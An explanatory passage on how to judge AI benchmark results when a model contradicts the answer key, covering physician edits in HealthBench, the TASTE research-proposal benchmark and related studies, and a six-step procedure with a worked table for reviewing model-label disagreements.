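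As the table above shows, a contradicting answer from a weak model is only weak evidence against the key, much weaker than one from a model that is nearly always right. The open-weight model GLM 5.3 solved only 21 of the 50 problems with web search, and some of its errors would have been obvious to an expert. On one problem in four dimensions, it and Gemini 3.8 Flash used formulas that hold only in five.

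Chandra and colleagues say they went back to the experts only about answers that Astra seemed to have got wrong. This would miss any mistake that Astra and an expert shared, but it does little harm with long numerical answers, because two independent mistakes will almost never produce the same number. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so a few shared mistakes are possible.

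### When doctors edit a model's reply

OpenAI used HealthBench to test whether physicians could improve its models' replies. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians' edits raised the scores of replies from September 2024 models, while physicians who wrote replies without help scored lowest. By April 2025, the newer models GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians, whose edits no longer improved the replies.

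The models' replies may still have contained errors that the scores missed, because HealthBench's rubrics contain only about ten criteria per conversation. A physician who removes a wrong dose gains no points unless one of the criteria covers the dose, and she may lose points if she shortens the reply. The grader, GPT-4.1, was also scoring its own replies. Doctors don't normally write long chat messages, so the low scores of those who worked alone may be a poor measure of their medical judgement. OpenAI could have learned more by asking other physicians to compare the edited and unedited replies, without knowing which was which, and to explain any difference that could affect the patient.

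### Judging research proposals

*TASTE*, an August 2026 benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The answer can't be looked up the way a doctor can look up a dose.

Baig and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. That researcher's preference became the label. They estimate that another of the researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

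The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others, which scored as low as about 41%, were statistically no better than chance (50%).

One reading of these scores is that the models have poor judgement. Some of their faults are clear regardless of who is right about the proposals. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though they could test this on only 18 comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives a similar impression of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which he describes as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom". He was describing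 how well it understands what users want, a different skill from choosing research projects.

The labels may instead record the taste of one group. All ten researchers came from the MATS fellowship programme or the Constellation research centre, and had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Even so, two researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Agreement was clearly above chance only for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, where it was 68%. It rose further when the test was restricted to large differences in score.

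The 77% figure isn't just the result of colleagues persuading each other, because the researchers who supplied it hadn't discussed the proposals with the person whose label they were checking. But it may be somewhat too high, because Baig and colleagues used the same data to choose the filters and to estimate agreement after filtering. It also can't show whether researchers from elsewhere would agree. When Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions, they traced 17% of the disagreements to somebody misreading a proposal. Another 23% came from different expectations about what experiments would find, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Experiments could in principle settle the disputes about expectations, but not those about how to weigh the three criteria.

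On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *TASTE* doubted that the test gave the researchers enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal.

Both readings are probably partly right. The sensitivity to order is a defect, but a model without it could still score badly because its priorities were different but defensible. Experienced researchers from other institutions could judge the same 92 pairs to help separate the two explanations. If they agree with the labels about 77% of the time, the labels reflect more than local taste, but if they agree only 55% of the time, a model's 60% doesn't indicate poor judgement.

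Another way is to score judgement by its results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models designed the experiments, and a separate program carried them out. A model that matched the best expert's result with half as much computing scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so by this measure it was better than the experts at choosing experiments. But Sherburn fixed the problems in advance, whereas the researchers in TASTE had to judge which problems were worth working on.

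*IdeaTaste* (2026) does cover the choice of problem. It compares proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of research but did far worse on specific approaches. This result can't show which of the two readings is right, because what a field publishes next depends on its researchers' taste as well as on which ideas are good.

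### How to review a disagreement

When a model contradicts a label on a question that does have a right answer, a developer can review it as follows:

1. If a program, a proof checker or a later test result can settle the question, use that first.
2. Find a reviewer who didn't write the label, and have her answer the question before she sees any other answer.
3. Show her the model's answer and the label in random order and in the same style, without telling her which is which.
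4. Ask for evidence as well as a verdict, and let her say that the question is unclear or that both answers are defensible.
5. Give her a random sample of items on which the model and the label agree, mixed in with the others.
6. Correct the labels and rescore every model on them, including those whose errors didn't prompt the review.

Hiding the source of each answer matters because a reviewer may defend a senior colleague's label or defer to a model she has heard is better than doctors. If every yes-or-no question shows both "yes" and "no" as candidate answers, she also can't tell which items are disputed.

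Evidence matters because an opinion without it only adds one more vote. Suppose the model answers "no pneumonia" for the film on which three of five radiologists reported pneumonia. If a sixth radiologist agrees with the model, the radiologists are tied at three to three. But if she finds a CT scan from the same day that shows clear lungs, the developer can correct the label however the radiologists voted. The physicists in TheoPhysEval conceded because they could find the mistakes in their own calculations.

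Developers are most likely to skip the fifth step, because items everyone agrees on seem to need no review. Take 1,000 yes-or-no items again, with 100 wrong labels and a model that is wrong on 50 items, for a true accuracy of 95%. The result of a review depends on where the model's errors fall.

| | All the model's errors fall on wrong labels | The errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 900 | 855 |
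| Label wrong, model right | 50 | 95 |
| Model wrong, label right | 0 | 45 |
| Both wrong, so they agree | 50 | 5 |
| Score against the original labels | 95% | 86% |
| Score after reviewing only the disagreements | 100% | 95.5% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 95% |

In the left-hand column, the model and the label disagree on 50 items, and a perfect reviewer finds that the model is right every time. The developer corrects those labels and reports a score of 100%. The other 50 wrong labels match the model's answers, so nobody reviews them. The original score happened to be correct, and the review made it less accurate. This outcome is most likely when the model learned from the same experts who wrote the test labels. In the right-hand column, reviewing only the disagreements brings the score from 86% to within half a point of the truth. If the developer had deleted the 140 disputed items instead,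 the model would have scored 100% here too.

The developer can't tell in advance which column describes her case, but checking a random sample of the agreements will help. In the left-hand column, 50 of the 950 agreements are wrong. A sample of 100 would contain about five of these, and would contain none less than 1% of the time. She can then estimate the model's accuracy by assuming that the share of wrong agreements is the same overall as in the sample. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 100 sampled agreements and about 2 with 300. In the right-hand column, only 5 of the 860 agreements are wrong, and a sample of 100 would contain none of them about half the time.

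These figures are based on the assumption that the reviewer is always right. If she is prone to the same mistakes as the original labellers, she will approve those mistakes, and only outside evidence such as a CT scan will reveal them.
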